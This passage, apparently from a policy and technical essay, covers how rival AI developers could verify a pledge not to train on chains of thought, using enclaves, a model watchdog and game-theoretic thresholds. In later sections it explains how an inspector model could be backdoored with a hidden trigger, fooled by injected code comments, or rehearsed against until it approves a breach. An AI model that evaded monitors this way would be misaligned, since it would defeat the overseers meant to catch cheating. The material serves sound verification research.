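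Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, illustrate it with two companies that want to know how many age groups they both sell to. Each company writes a 1 for every group it targets and a 0 for every other group. With five groups, A might have 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and B might have 0, 1, 1, 0, 0. A small circuit compares the lists. It has one AND gate per age group, which outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, and it adds up the results. Here the answer is 1. The companies can run this circuit without showing each other their lists, using a method known as garbled circuits:

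1. A picks two random keys for every wire in the circuit, one standing for 0 and the other for 1. For each gate, it encrypts the correct output key under each possible pair of input keys and shuffles the results.
2. A sends B the encrypted gates, along with the keys for A's own list. The keys look random, so B can't tell which ones stand for 1.
3. B obtains the keys for its own list by oblivious transfer, a protocol that gives B one of two keys without revealing to A which one B took or letting B see the other.
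4. With one key per input, B can decrypt exactly one entry at each gate. It works through the circuit to the final keys, and A supplies what B needs to turn those into a number.

The work grows with the size of the circuit. Five age groups need only a few gates, but a language model performs billions of arithmetic steps for every token (a word or part of a word) it writes. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) collects speeds from earlier work on running language models this way. One system took about five minutes per token with a model of 7 billion weights, which is small by current standards, and another took about eight. At five minutes per token, a watchdog would need about three and a half days to write 1,000 tokens of reasoning before its verdict.

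Multi-party computation does not check whether the inputs are true. If developer B enters a false log, both developers receive a result computed correctly from false data. The same would happen if they gave their inputs to a perfectly honest person to do the computation.

### A language model as the third party

Shumailov and colleagues argue that a capable model could serve as an honest, discreet third party if the parties constrain it tightly enough. They call this arrangement a trusted capable model environment, in which the parties agree on a model, a prompt, the form of the inputs and a list of permitted outputs. For the classic puzzle of two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer, the inputs would be two whole numbers and the only permitted outputs would be "first" and "second".

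Cryptography already solves the millionaires' problem with little computation. A model is worth using when nobody can write the function F down exactly. In one of their examples, a regulator wants to know whether a business stores its customers' private data insecurely, and the business wants to protect its secrets. They agree on a model and a prompt, and the model reads the business's code and database and can answer only YES or NO. A and B could use the same arrangement, with the relying developer in place of the regulator and training code in place of customer data.

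Shumailov and colleagues set three conditions. First, the model must be stateless, meaning that it keeps nothing from the data it reads. Second, the routes for information in and out must be explicit and frozen, and the parties must be able to verify that the agreed model, prompt and constraints are in use. Third, the model must be trustworthy and good enough at the task. To illustrate a system that fully meets these conditions, they imagine a model built directly into a chip. The parties X-ray the chip and compare it with the blueprints, put it in a metal cage that blocks radio signals, and cut the power to erase its memory. The model can answer only with a number from 1 to 10. They say that existing technology meets each condition only partly.

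Even with such a chip, the parties would have to trust the model's judgement without the kind of proof cryptographers can give for a protocol. Part of this gap is permanent, because a question in ordinary language has no exact F to check the answer against.

The one experiment by Shumailov and colleagues went badly. They generated 1,000 random graphs (networks of 5 to 25 points, some of them joined by lines) and gave each point one of three colours. A colouring was correct if no two joined points had the same colour, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash had to check this. It was right only 35% of the time. Of the colourings it approved, 83% were correct, but it approved only 14% of the correct ones. The prompt may have made this worse, since it described the colours as numbered 1 to 3 but gave an example numbered 0 to 2. The model is also small and old, and newer ones should do much better. Gemini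 succeeded more often when asked to write a program that does the check, so a watchdog should probably use ordinary code for exact checks and the model for questions that need judgement.

The parties can fully verify what runs inside an enclave only if the watchdog model's weights are open. But open weights would let B run its own copy before the real inspection and search for files that fool it.

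Duddu and He built a working version on Intel and Nvidia hardware that supports enclaves. They tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion weights. In their first task, one party supplied a private document with certain names and details marked as secret, and other parties asked questions about it. Some questions were attacks, optimised by software that already knew the secrets and tried to make the model repeat them.

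Running the model in an enclave did nothing to stop these attacks, because the answers themselves contained the secrets. Duddu and He therefore trained the models to resist the attacks, and added a second model that checked each answer and rewrote any that revealed secret information. The table shows how often an attack extracted at least one secret, counting paraphrased secrets.

| Model | No defences | With training | With training and checking |
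|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 100% | 20% | 3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100% | 12% | 1% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 59% | 21% | 2% |

The last column may be too favourable. Duddu and He used the same model, Qwen3-8B, to check the answers and to judge afterwards whether anything had leaked, so it could have missed the same paraphrased leak both times. The rate of word-for-word leaks, measured separately without a judge, was about 1% for all three models.

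The defences reduced accuracy only slightly in this task. In another, where the model had to find what several private lists had in common, Gemma's score fell from 0.78 to 0.64 out of 1. An answer took 2 to 3 seconds, checking it took another 8.6, and rewriting it, when needed, took 29.4 more. The slowest answers took well under a minute, while the encrypted systems took minutes to produce a single token.

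A watchdog would be harder to attack than these models, because A and B would agree on a fixed prompt and receive one of three answers, while the attackers in this experiment wrote their own questions and got free text back. But the watchdog's task is also harder, since judging a training codebase takes more skill than answering questions about a short passage.

### Revealing secrets only to those who reciprocate

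A watchdog keeps each side's secrets from the other. Agents that can make binding promises can instead reveal their secrets only to agents that make suitable promises in return. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) works out when this helps.

Their example is a territorial dispute in which country 1 doesn't know whether country 2's army is strong or weak, and considers the two equally likely. Suppose, for illustration, that the territory is worth 1, war does 0.1 of damage to each side, and country 2 would win with probability 0.8 if its army is strong and 0.2 if it is weak. Country 1 makes a single offer, and if country 2 rejects it they fight. A strong country 2 expects 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 from war, so it rejects anything less, while a weak one expects 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1.

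Country 1 could offer 0.7, which both types would accept, and keep 0.3. Or it could offer 0.1, in which case it keeps 0.9 if country 2 is weak and expects 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 from a war if country 2 is strong. The low offer is worth 0.5 on average, which is more than 0.3, so country 1 makes it, and a strong country 2 goes to war.

Country 2 could let inspectors in to prove its strength. But they would also discover which of two places is poorly defended, and country 1 could then make a surprise attack there. Country 1 would raise its offer to 0.7 at most, which is no more than country 2 expects from war. Since the better offer wouldn't make up for the surprise attack, country 2 keeps the inspectors out and fights.

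Conditional disclosure solves this by having country 2 commit to admitting inspectors only if country 1 has bound itself to a particular split and to not exploiting the weak spot. If a strong country 2 gets a share of 0.8 and country 1 gets 0.2, each gets 0.1 more than it would from war.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a general result that resembles the one for the merge game. With conditional promises and conditional disclosure, players can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each of them at least the payoff the others could limit it to. Players who keep the agreement share their information with one another. If one player deviates, the rest punish it together and withhold their information from it, because a punishment may work only while the deviator is uncertain. In earlier models where players disclosed to everyone, a deviator could exploit what it had learned, and fewer agreements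 were possible.

They also wrote a program that puts this into practice by running the other players' programs. With a small probability ε, it cooperates and discloses without checking the others, so the chain of calls eventually ends. This makes it slightly exploitable. If u is the largest payoff in the game, a player can gain at most u((1 − ε)⁻² − 1) by deviating. With u = 5 and ε = 0.01, that is about 0.1.

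The agents must still read each other's programs without learning secrets. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that each agent put a copy of itself into a secure box. The copies read each other's full code and report to the agents outside only what each side's rules allow. If a copy tries to send out anything more, the box deletes its contents. The box resembles a watchdog's sealed setting, except that the agents' own copies do the judging instead of a third party. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that neither today's AI systems nor human institutions can be transparent enough, or commit themselves firmly enough, for any of this. They also doubt that neural networks from separate developers could understand each other's commitments unless the developers coordinated beforehand.

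Inspecting B's training code poses the same problem as inspecting country 2's army, because the evidence that would reassure A would also reveal secrets that A could exploit. Conditional disclosure would require a credible promise from A not to use what it learned, which would be very hard to check. A watchdog instead separates the evidence from the secrets. In the army example, an inspector who could report only "strong" or "weak" would remove country 2's reason for refusing inspection, even if country 1 promised nothing.

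### How accurate the verdict has to be

A real watchdog will make mistakes. To calculate how many A and B can tolerate, suppose the watchdog inspects A, and B complies unless the watchdog reports a breach, in which case B cheats. The watchdog reports a breach with probability d if A cheats and with probability f if A complies.

A compliant A gets 3 if the watchdog clears it and 0 if not, for an average of 3(1 − f). A cheating A gets 5 if it escapes detection and 1 if it is caught, for an average of 5(1 − d) + d. Compliance pays when

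3(1 − f) > 5(1 − d) + d, which simplifies to d > (2 + 3f)/4.

| False report rate f | Detection rate d must exceed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 10% | 57.5% |
| 20% | 65% |
| 40% | 80% |
| 67% | 100% |

A watchdog that never reports a compliant developer needs to catch only a little over half of all breaches. False reports raise the detection rate required because they make compliance less rewarding, and once about two thirds of compliant runs lead to a report, even perfect detection isn't enough. Gemini rejected 86% of the correct graph colourings, and a watchdog that reported compliant developers that often would give them no reason to comply. A watchdog that issued reports at random would also fail, because it would report breaches and compliant runs at the same rate (d = f).

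The threshold also depends on the four payoffs. With R, P, T and S defined as before, the condition is d > (T − R + f(R − S))/(T − P). If a lone cheater got 9 instead of 5, a watchdog with no false reports would have to catch more than 75% of breaches.

This assumes that A knows both error rates and cares only about its average payoff, and that the verdict arrives before B acts. It ignores the possibility of an "unsure" verdict. It also treats d as fixed, but d depends on how much of the evidence the watchdog samples and how well the breach is hidden. A would choose whichever breach is hardest to find, so d should be the detection rate for a well-hidden breach.

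The calculation covers a single round. If a report also deprived A of the benefit of mutual compliance in the next three rounds, worth 2 per round, the condition would become d > (2 + 9f)/10. With a false report rate of 10%, the watchdog would then need to catch more than 29% of breaches, down from 57.5%. False reports would also do more damage, because each one would interrupt cooperation for longer.

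B would still gain by cheating when the watchdog clears A, so something else has to hold B to its promise, such as the watchdog's inspection of B. B also benefits from false reports against A, because each one gives B an excuse to cheat against a compliant A and collect 5 instead of 3. If a fraction f of the reports on a compliant A are false, B's average payoff rises from 3 to 3 + 2f. A developer that could make the watchdog slightly too suspicious of its rival would therefore have a reason to do it.

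## Writing a rule the watchdog can check

The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the largest AI developers, has already published advice close to A and B's rule. *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends that developers, "all else equal", prefer not to train chains of thought to "look nice". No watchdog could enforce that wording, because a developer that ignored it could reply that all else had not been equal, and nothing in its files would show whether that was true. A and B have to turn their promise into a question that the watchdog can answer from a company's records, and how hard that is depends on what the rule is about.

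### Five kinds of rule

| The rule is about | Example | Evidence that would settle it | Judgement left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Is the model B is running on the approved list? | A fingerprint of the weights, and proof that B's machines run those weights | Almost none |
| Quantity | Did B train with fewer than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations? | Model size, amount of data, chip records | A little: what counts as one training run |
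| Process | Did B use the chain of thought as a training signal? | Training code, settings and logs | Some: what counts as using it |
| Behaviour on tests | Does B's model give itself away when it attempts sabotage? | Test results from the model B really uses | A lot: whether the tests resemble real use |
| Aims | Would B's model turn on A? | Nobody knows | Nearly all of it |

Rules about a model's identity are the easiest to check. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes checking a model against a list as unambiguous and deterministic, but notes that deciding which models belong on the list takes judgement. *TOPLOC*, by Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), describes a way to compress a model's intermediate calculations into a record of only 258 bytes for every 32 tokens the model writes. A checker with the same model repeats the calculation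 and compares the result with the record. In the paper's experiments, this caught every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms.

Quantity rules must define what they count. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* covers treaties that cap the computing power of a training run or require a licence for it. A common estimate of the number of operations in a run is six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens. A model with 70 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is under the limit in the table. If B later trains the same model on another 10 trillion tokens, that adds 4.2 × 10²⁴. Each run is under the limit, but their total exceeds it, so the rule must specify whether they count as one run.

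Tests of behaviour are harder to agree on, although they can produce solid evidence. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a prototype that runs a benchmark on a private model inside an enclave and publishes a signed result. This costs 2.2 times as much as running the model on an ordinary processor and 21.7 times as much as running it on a graphics chip. The signature shows that the test ran on the model B supplied. B might supply a weaker model than the one it uses, so a behaviour rule needs an identity rule beside it. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says model identification could catch this substitution. Baker (2025) gives an example that combines both kinds of rule, in which states deploy powerful models widely only after evaluating their risks. MIRI adds that AI capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them.

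There is no agreed evidence of a model's aims, but sometimes the parties can test its abilities instead. In the online discussion *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, one participant proposes that developers use a model internally only if it fails at difficult sabotage tasks whenever a monitor is watching. The testers push the model to do its best at sabotage, so they measure whether it could fool the monitor, regardless of whether it would choose to. If it couldn't, the model is tolerable even if its aims are unknown.

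### Should the rule cover training or its results?

That proposal is also an alternative to A and B's rule. A and B want chains of thought that monitors can rely on, so they could test for that directly instead of regulating training methods. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced such tests. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* lists four indicators that developers could publish, covering the quality of the reasoning text and how well monitoring works. It finds that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publishes all four.

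Another participant objects that a results rule leads to disputes at the worst moment, because by the time anyone can test the model, the company has paid for it and wants to release it. Its staff will dispute whether the testers pushed the model too hard, and a failed test could mean repeating a very expensive training run. The tests also cover only the kinds of misbehaviour that people already know to look for. The first participant replies that it is easier to get a company to drop a technique once there is evidence that it does harm.

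For two rivals, the objection is more persuasive, because a process rule specifies before training what B may not do, and the watchdog can check compliance from records. But B could follow the rule and still end up with a model whose reasoning is unreadable for some other reason. The second participant suggests having both commitments, which would cover that case but require a second inspection.

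### What Rice's theorem rules out

Some rules cannot be checked for every program, however good the inspector. A property of programs is behavioural if any two programs that do the same thing on every input, where running forever counts as doing something, either both have it or both lack it. It is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Rice's theorem, proved in the early 1950s, is that for any non-trivial behavioural property, no procedure can take an arbitrary program and always decide correctly whether the program has it.

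The proof shows that such a procedure could be used to tell whether any program stops on any given input, which Turing proved impossible in 1936. Suppose a checker could decide some behavioural property, and that a program which runs forever on every input lacks it. (If it has the property, the same argument works with the opposite property.) Let G be a program that has the property. For any program M and any input to it, we can build a new program that first runs M on that input, ignores the result, and then acts exactly like G. If M stops, the new program behaves like G and has the property. If M never stops, the new program never reaches G, so it lacks the property. The checker's answer would therefore reveal whether M stops.

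"This program never cheats" is a non-trivial behavioural property, so no watchdog can decide it for all programs. But the theorem leaves A and B a good deal of room:

- **Particular programs.** Many programs have easy proofs. One that consists of the single instruction "comply" never cheats.
- **Programs written for checking.** The agreement can require B to write its code in a restricted form. The theorem also says nothing about properties of the text, such as whether one file ever refers to another.
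- **Bounded runs.** Anyone can find out what a program does in its first million steps by running it for a million steps. A finished training run is bounded in this way.
- **Statistical answers.** If at least 1% of training episodes broke the rule, 300 episodes picked at random would include a bad one with a probability of about 95%.
- **A third answer.** A checker that may return "unsure" can be right every time it returns yes or no.

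Bounded questions can still be too large to answer. A language model does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each token, so it is easy to find out what it does with one prompt. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. Nobody could try them all to confirm that the model never behaves a certain way, and a random sample might miss the one prompt that triggers the behaviour. This is another reason for A and B to ask about a past training run instead of the finished model.

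### The auditor in a box

In 2026 a small team built a prototype that applies a signed rule to private data. They call it an auditor in a box. It runs an open language model inside an enclave. *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute* describes its protocol.

The two parties first agree on a plan, which is a graph of inputs, steps and outputs. Each step is either a piece of Python code, which both parties sign word for word, or a call to a named open model. The signatures cover the steps and how they connect. Each party then encrypts its data so that only the enclave can read it. The enclave runs the plan and releases only the outputs that the plan allows. Both parties must sign again to change the plan.

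Each call to a model comes with a constitution, a written policy that the call must satisfy. The parties use it to limit which questions one of them may ask. In the team's main application, an AI company wants to monitor a customer's conversations for misuse, and the customer fears that the company will also look for other things. The company submits its question as a prompt, and a model inside the enclave checks the prompt against the agreed policy. If the model marks it invalid, the question never runs.

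In the worked example, a user uploads a batch of her own chat messages. The company may ask only what share of the conversations are about work and what share are personal. The enclave checks the question against the constitution and sorts the conversations. Ordinary code then scans the result for personal details and applies a minimum group size of three, and a final check compares the output with the policy. The company receives only the two totals. A log that nobody can edit afterwards records the signatures, the outcome of each stage and any appeals, but not the data.

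The team also describes a use very close to A and B's. An outside evaluator with access to a developer's systems would work out which questions are worth asking, such as whether the developer is training on the chain of thought. The evaluator would turn these questions into a plan that gives perhaps one yes or no a week, and return from time to time to check that the plan was still connected to the real training system.

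The prototype is far from ready for this, as its team acknowledges. Anyone can sign in to the demonstration as both parties and see both sides' data. A restart may erase plans and data, and two ordinary users would struggle to operate it. No adversary has yet tried to break it. Like the arrangement that Shumailov and colleagues describe, the prototype depends on secure hardware and a trustworthy model. Even a capable model could not answer some questions, because the box lacks the necessary context, such as how a company's scheduling software divides its computers among projects.

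OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* described part of this idea earlier. An auditor writes code using fake data, the owner approves the code, and the auditor receives only its output on the real data. The prototype adds a model for the questions that need judgement.

### A and B's rule, written out

A and B want to forbid only rewards that depend on what the chain of thought looks like. The rule "No training signal may affect the chain of thought" would also ban the standard way of training reasoning models, which is to reward correct answers. Rewarding a correct answer makes everything the model wrote on the way to it more likely, including the reasoning.

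Let x be the task, c the chain of thought, and y everything else the model produces, meaning its answer and its actions. The score r that the model gets in training must not change if only the reasoning changes:

r(x, c, y) = r(x, c′, y) for any two chains of thought c and c′.

This is exact, but it is a behavioural property of B's grading code, so Rice's theorem applies. A and B can replace it with a stricter rule about how the code is built: no program, model or person that scores, filters or ranks training examples may receive c, or anything made from c other than y. This works because a grader can't reward reasoning it never receives. To check the new rule, the watchdog has to trace where data goes, which is much easier than predicting what a grader would do with it.

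A plan for inspecting B's training of a model M could look like this.

```
INPUTS FROM B
 1. Training code, settings and grader instructions for M
 2. Log of what each grader received and the score it gave
 3. List of earlier models whose weights or outputs B used to train M
 4. The fingerprints B gave A when the run ended
STEPS
 5. Code:  do files 1 to 3 match the fingerprints in 4?
 6. Code:  in what share of episodes did a grader receive
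           text copied from the chain of thought?
 7. Model: could any score, filter or ranking depend on the chain
           of thought, directly or through a summary?
 8. Code:  has every model in list 3 passed its own inspection?
OUTPUT
 9. NO      if 5 fails, if 6 is above the agreed limit, or if 7 is yes
    YES     if 5 and 8 pass, 6 is within the limit, and 7 is no
    UNSURE  otherwise
```

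YES means B kept the rule. The watchdog also answers NO if a fingerprint doesn't match, because otherwise B could avoid a bad verdict by handing over a damaged file. The plan also needs a constitution to govern any follow-up questions from A. It might allow questions about how B's graders get their inputs and forbid questions about B's data, methods or results. Without it, A could work out B's secrets through repeated questions, since 20 yes-or-no answers can pick out one possibility from about a million.

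### The awkward cases

Most of the drafting would deal with cases where honest people could disagree about what the rule means. The rulings below are one reasonable way to settle them.

| Case | Ruling | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A grader reads a summary of the reasoning | Breach | The summary is made from c |
| B penalises long reasoning to save computing power | Allowed if the plan lists it | Length is made from c but reveals little of its content |
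| Staff read the reasoning and repair a faulty task | Allowed | Nobody scores the reasoning |
| Staff discard versions of M whose reasoning looks bad | Breach | This selects for reasoning that looks good |
| B trains M to repeat its reasoning in the answer, then grades the answer | Breach | The answer has become a second copy of c |

The code in step 6 searches for copied text, so it would miss a summary in different words, which only the model in step 7 could catch. The two rulings about staff are even harder to check, because they differ in why somebody made a decision, and the training logs may not record the reason.

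Distillation, in which a developer trains one model to imitate another, raises a different problem. Suppose B grades the reasoning of a model T until it looks harmless, and then trains M on T's writing. M picks up the polished style even though no grader scored M's own reasoning, so the logs from M's training are clean. Step 8 is meant to catch this, but T might belong to a third company that refuses inspection. Allowing such models would let B pay someone else to do the forbidden training, while banning them would deprive B of a useful source of data. The plan above returns UNSURE in this case. A and B would also have to exempt ordinary web text, which contains a lot of untraceable writing by other models.

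Developers can also grade chains of thought by accident, and both leading developers already have. OpenAI disclosed that it had done so in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* estimates that this evidence removed about 80% of the added concern. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic did the same in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and that this was at least its second such incident.

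The limit in step 6 caps the share of episodes that can be exposed, regardless of intent. With a limit of, say, 0.1%, a small slip passes, but an exposure of 8% is a breach whatever caused it. Honest developers would regularly fail if a single exposed episode counted as a breach. If the rule excused accidents, the watchdog would have to judge intent, and every developer that cheated would claim to have been careless. Ignoring intent is harsh on careless developers, but the training affects the model in the same way whether or not the exposure was deliberate.

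### When techniques change

A rule about the chain of thought assumes that the model writes one. *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, by Delaney, Guest and Araujo, argues for protecting the practice of reading it, and the companion post *On keeping chains of thought monitorable* names new model designs as the most worrying threat to that practice. In a design known as neuralese, the model passes long lists of numbers back to itself instead of words. B could adopt this design and still comply with the rule, because there would be no reasoning text for a grader to read. A and B would need a second clause that bans such designs. One participant in the neuralese discussion thinks this clause would be fairly easy to write, since the designs have a precise mathematical definition.

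Nobody can foresee every change of this kind, so the agreement needs a procedure for amendments. A commenter on *Chain of Thought Monitorability* said that commitments in general should include legitimate ways to modify them, but that this flexibility weakens them. Requiring both signatures, as the prototype does, stops A from quietly widening an inspection, but it also lets B veto the repair of a loophole that B is using. It would help if the plan expired after every generation of models unless both sides signed it again, because a developer that blocked a reasonable repair would then risk losing the whole agreement.

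Improving the inspection is simpler than changing the rule. Cankaya proposes keeping the original records so inspectors can screen them again with newer software. A developer that hides a breach today would then have to evade tools that don't exist yet. This is fair to B as long as the later inspection applies the rule in force during training. Applying a new rule to an old run would punish B for something it was allowed to do.

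### Why each side will draft loopholes

A developer that finds a loophole gets the benefit of being the only cheater, while the watchdog reports that it is complying. Each developer also knows its own plans better than the other's, so it can push for wording that mostly restricts its rival, even though the rule applies equally to both. If B is about to introduce a grader that reads summaries, B's lawyers will argue that summaries are harmless. If A penalises long reasoning and B doesn't, B can propose a ban on length penalties and describe it as a safety measure.

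A and B could add a catch-all clause against "any method with a similar effect". It would close many loopholes, but it would also leave more to the watchdog's judgement and so lead to more false reports. As in the earlier single-round table, false reports raise the detection rate that the watchdog needs. Suppose that under a narrow rule the watchdog catches 60% of well-hidden breaches, above the 50% it needs, and never accuses a compliant developer. If the catch-all raises detection to 75% and false reports to 20%, the required rate rises to 65% and the rule still works. If false reports reach 40%, the required rate is 80%, so 75% detection is too low and the broader rule deters less than the narrow one.

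The developers could estimate these rates by testing the draft plan before they sign. Each would write a set of invented training projects, some clean and some with a breach hidden as well as its engineers can manage. They would agree on the right verdict for each project and run the plan on all of them. The prototype's plan builder already includes a simple version of this test, which shows how the error rates change with the wording of a prompt. Disagreements about the right verdict would be at least as useful as the error rates, because they would come up before either company had accused the other of anything.

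## Choosing an inspector both sides can trust

In step 7 of A and B's plan, a language model judges whether B's scores could depend on the chain of thought, so the companies have to agree on which model to use. Each would worry that the other had given the model a hidden loyalty by training it to favour one side, but only in certain circumstances. For example, B might train a model that inspects honestly unless a file contains a particular odd comment, in which case it approves everything. Testing would probably miss this, because only B knows which comment to try. Trestman cites research in which sleeper agents, models trained to behave differently when they are being tested, kept their hidden behaviour after later safety training.

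A also has to worry about rehearsal, in which B uses a copy of the inspector to search privately for a file that will fool the inspector. The inspector must also be able to understand a large, unfamiliar codebase.

| Inspector of B | Who could have planted a loyalty | Who can rehearse in private | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's own model | A | A; B can practise only on A's public service, where A may notice | Among the best available |
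| An open-weight model | Its maker, or anyone who got text into its training data | Both | Usually below the best closed models |
| A jointly trained model | Either company, through poisoned data | Both, unless the weights stay sealed | Limited by what each will contribute |
| A neutral body's model | The body, or whoever made the model it started from | The body | Limited by its budget |
| A panel of several models | Nobody alone, unless they control a majority | Depends on the members | At best above its members, at several times the cost |

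### A rival's model

A's model would be a very capable inspector, but A has a motive, described earlier, to make it too suspicious of B. A could also use the verdict to steal information, for example by training the model to answer "unsure" whenever B's code uses a certain technique. B couldn't tell this from an ordinary "unsure". Since B's model inspects A in return, B could retaliate against obvious bias. But if both companies came to expect unfair verdicts, they would stop acting on them.

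The closest that real rivals have come to this arrangement was in June and July 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. All these models were already public. Each company used the other's API, a service through which outside programs send prompts to a model, and each relaxed some of its safety filters so that the tests could run.

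In Anthropic's largest test, one Claude model invented situations and played the people in them, while another scored how the tested model behaved. The scores came from about 1,000 conversations with 32 turns each and 250 with 80 turns each. The scoring model did not know which model it was judging unless the tested model identified itself, which was rare.

Claude did not obviously favour Anthropic's models. On most tests, o3 did about as well as Anthropic's best public models, or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more readily helped simulated users with harmful projects, such as planning attacks. OpenAI found that the Claude models followed a developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them, but resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) less well than o3 and o4-mini. In tests for invented facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of questions.

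Some of the bias was accidental. Anthropic ran most of its tests in software built for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-use errors in about 6% of transcripts. Bowman and colleagues attribute these errors almost entirely to their own software. In one of OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Claude matched o3 only after OpenAI allowed for mistakes by its automatic grader. The companies exchanged results before publishing, so they had a chance to catch misunderstandings. B would have no such chance with a watchdog that returns a single word, so A and B would have to find these errors beforehand, when they test the plan on invented projects.

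The exercise showed how released models behaved in artificial situations, but neither company inspected the other's training records, so it fell far short of certification. Anthropic also could not use tests that depend on a model's private reasoning text, so it could not have checked a rule like A and B's. Bowman and colleagues expect such exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing, because they take a lot of organising and require skill with unfamiliar models. According to Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's special access soon afterwards in a dispute over terms of use.

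### The attempt to repeat it

*OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* (The Information, September 2026) reported that the companies had nearly agreed on another round of testing. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) describes a legally binding agreement still under negotiation. AzerNEWS's *OpenAI said to have been nearing AI deal with Anthropic* adds that the agreement excluded unreleased models and barred each company from keeping the other's data. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) says the companies abandoned the deal at the contract stage for unknown reasons, but this claim rests on a second-hand summary. Neither company appears to have published results from a second round.

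They may still be cooperating in other ways. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, cites a Bloomberg report in which an OpenAI executive said the company had been working with both rivals on safety for several weeks.

Ehsan suggests why such a deal is hard to sign. A tester learns where its rival's model is weak, and could use the model's answers to train a cheaper imitation. A watchdog would largely avoid both problems, because it would reveal only its verdict. Ehsan also raises a legal problem. A company that releases a model after a documented warning has created evidence against itself. A watchdog would not solve this, because its "no" would be such a warning, and a company could avoid receiving one by staying out of the agreement.

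### Cross-lab monitoring on a neutral server

For A's model to inspect B, either A must send its secret weights to B's machines or B must send its secret files to A's. A proposal known as cross-lab monitoring avoids this by having the companies send the weights and the files to a server that neither controls. In the proposal, A's own AI does A's work, and A sends its most critical code to the server. B sends the weights of a monitoring model, which flags catastrophic actions by A's AI. The companies can also swap roles.

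B would want proof that A was using the model only for monitoring, since A could otherwise use it for AI research. A would want to give that proof without revealing what its AIs were doing. The proposal suggests something like a zero-knowledge proof, but "only for monitoring" is hard to define precisely enough for such a proof. It would be simpler for the server to accept only a fixed prompt and release only a flag, because A could do very little research that way.

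The flags in this proposal go to A, so they serve as a safety measure for A but don't certify A's compliance to B. For their pact, the companies would have to send the results to B as well. The arrangement could also make an AI-assisted coup harder. If A's leaders had trained A's models to help them seize power, a monitor built by B would be unlikely to share that loyalty.

### What open weights give away

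With an open-weight model, both companies can test the inspector, examine its weights and check its fingerprint, but they still have to trust its maker. The auditor-in-a-box prototype described earlier uses an open Google model in its worked example, which would be an awkward choice if Google were one of the rivals.

Having a copy of the model helps an attacker more than an examiner. A would have to rule out every possible trigger before it could trust the model, while B needs only one file that fools it. That file might contain a prompt injection, which is text that diverts the model from its task, such as a code comment instructing it to answer yes. Injections rarely work reliably on the first try, but B can test them on its own machines until one does.

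The prototype's team suggests drawing the model at random from an agreed pool when the inspection starts. The team says an injection would then have to fool every model in the pool, but this is too optimistic, because B only has to fool enough of them to make cheating worthwhile. With A and B's payoffs, the watchdog must catch more than 50% of breaches in a single round to deter B. Suppose the pool has five models, there are no false reports, and any model B can't fool always catches the breach. B then only has to fool three of the five, which lowers the chance of detection to 40%.

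| Models B can fool | Chance of catching B | Is one round enough to deter B? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 80% | Yes |
| 2 of 5 | 60% | Yes |
| 3 of 5 | 40% | No |
| 4 of 5 | 20% | No |

If a lone cheater got 9, the earlier threshold of 75% would apply, and B would need to fool only two models. With the original payoffs, if B also lost three later rounds of cooperation when caught, it would have to fool at least four. B has copies of all five and can work on a single file until it fools as many of them as possible, so the pool should contain models from different makers. The draw must also come after B hands over its files, or B could tailor them to the chosen model.

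The team also suggests that each side put its own secret filter in front of the model to catch injections. A can trust a filter it wrote, and B can't test injections in advance on a filter it has never seen. But A's filter would read B's files without B knowing what the filter was looking for, so the team would give it read-only access and let it release only a few bits.

A could abuse even a one-bit alarm by writing a filter that raises it whenever B's code uses a technique that interests A. The alarm would then reveal a secret and cast suspicion on B. To prevent this, the alarm could stay inside the sealed inspection and trigger a second reading by a different model. A would still see only the final verdict, which the filter could influence but not determine.

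### Training an inspector together

Another option, suggested by Leskelä's proposal for a jointly built overseer, is for A and B to agree on training code and data and train the inspector on a machine that both watch. Each would search the other's data for examples meant to make the inspector loyal to the other side. This search would be very hard because capable models are trained on enormous amounts of text.

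If both companies keep the inspector's weights, both can practise fooling it. They could instead start the training from random numbers that neither has seen and leave the weights sealed in the machine. B could still train a similar model from the same recipe and practise on that, but it wouldn't know whether its tricks would work on the real inspector. A could then examine the finished inspector only through tests that both companies had agreed on.

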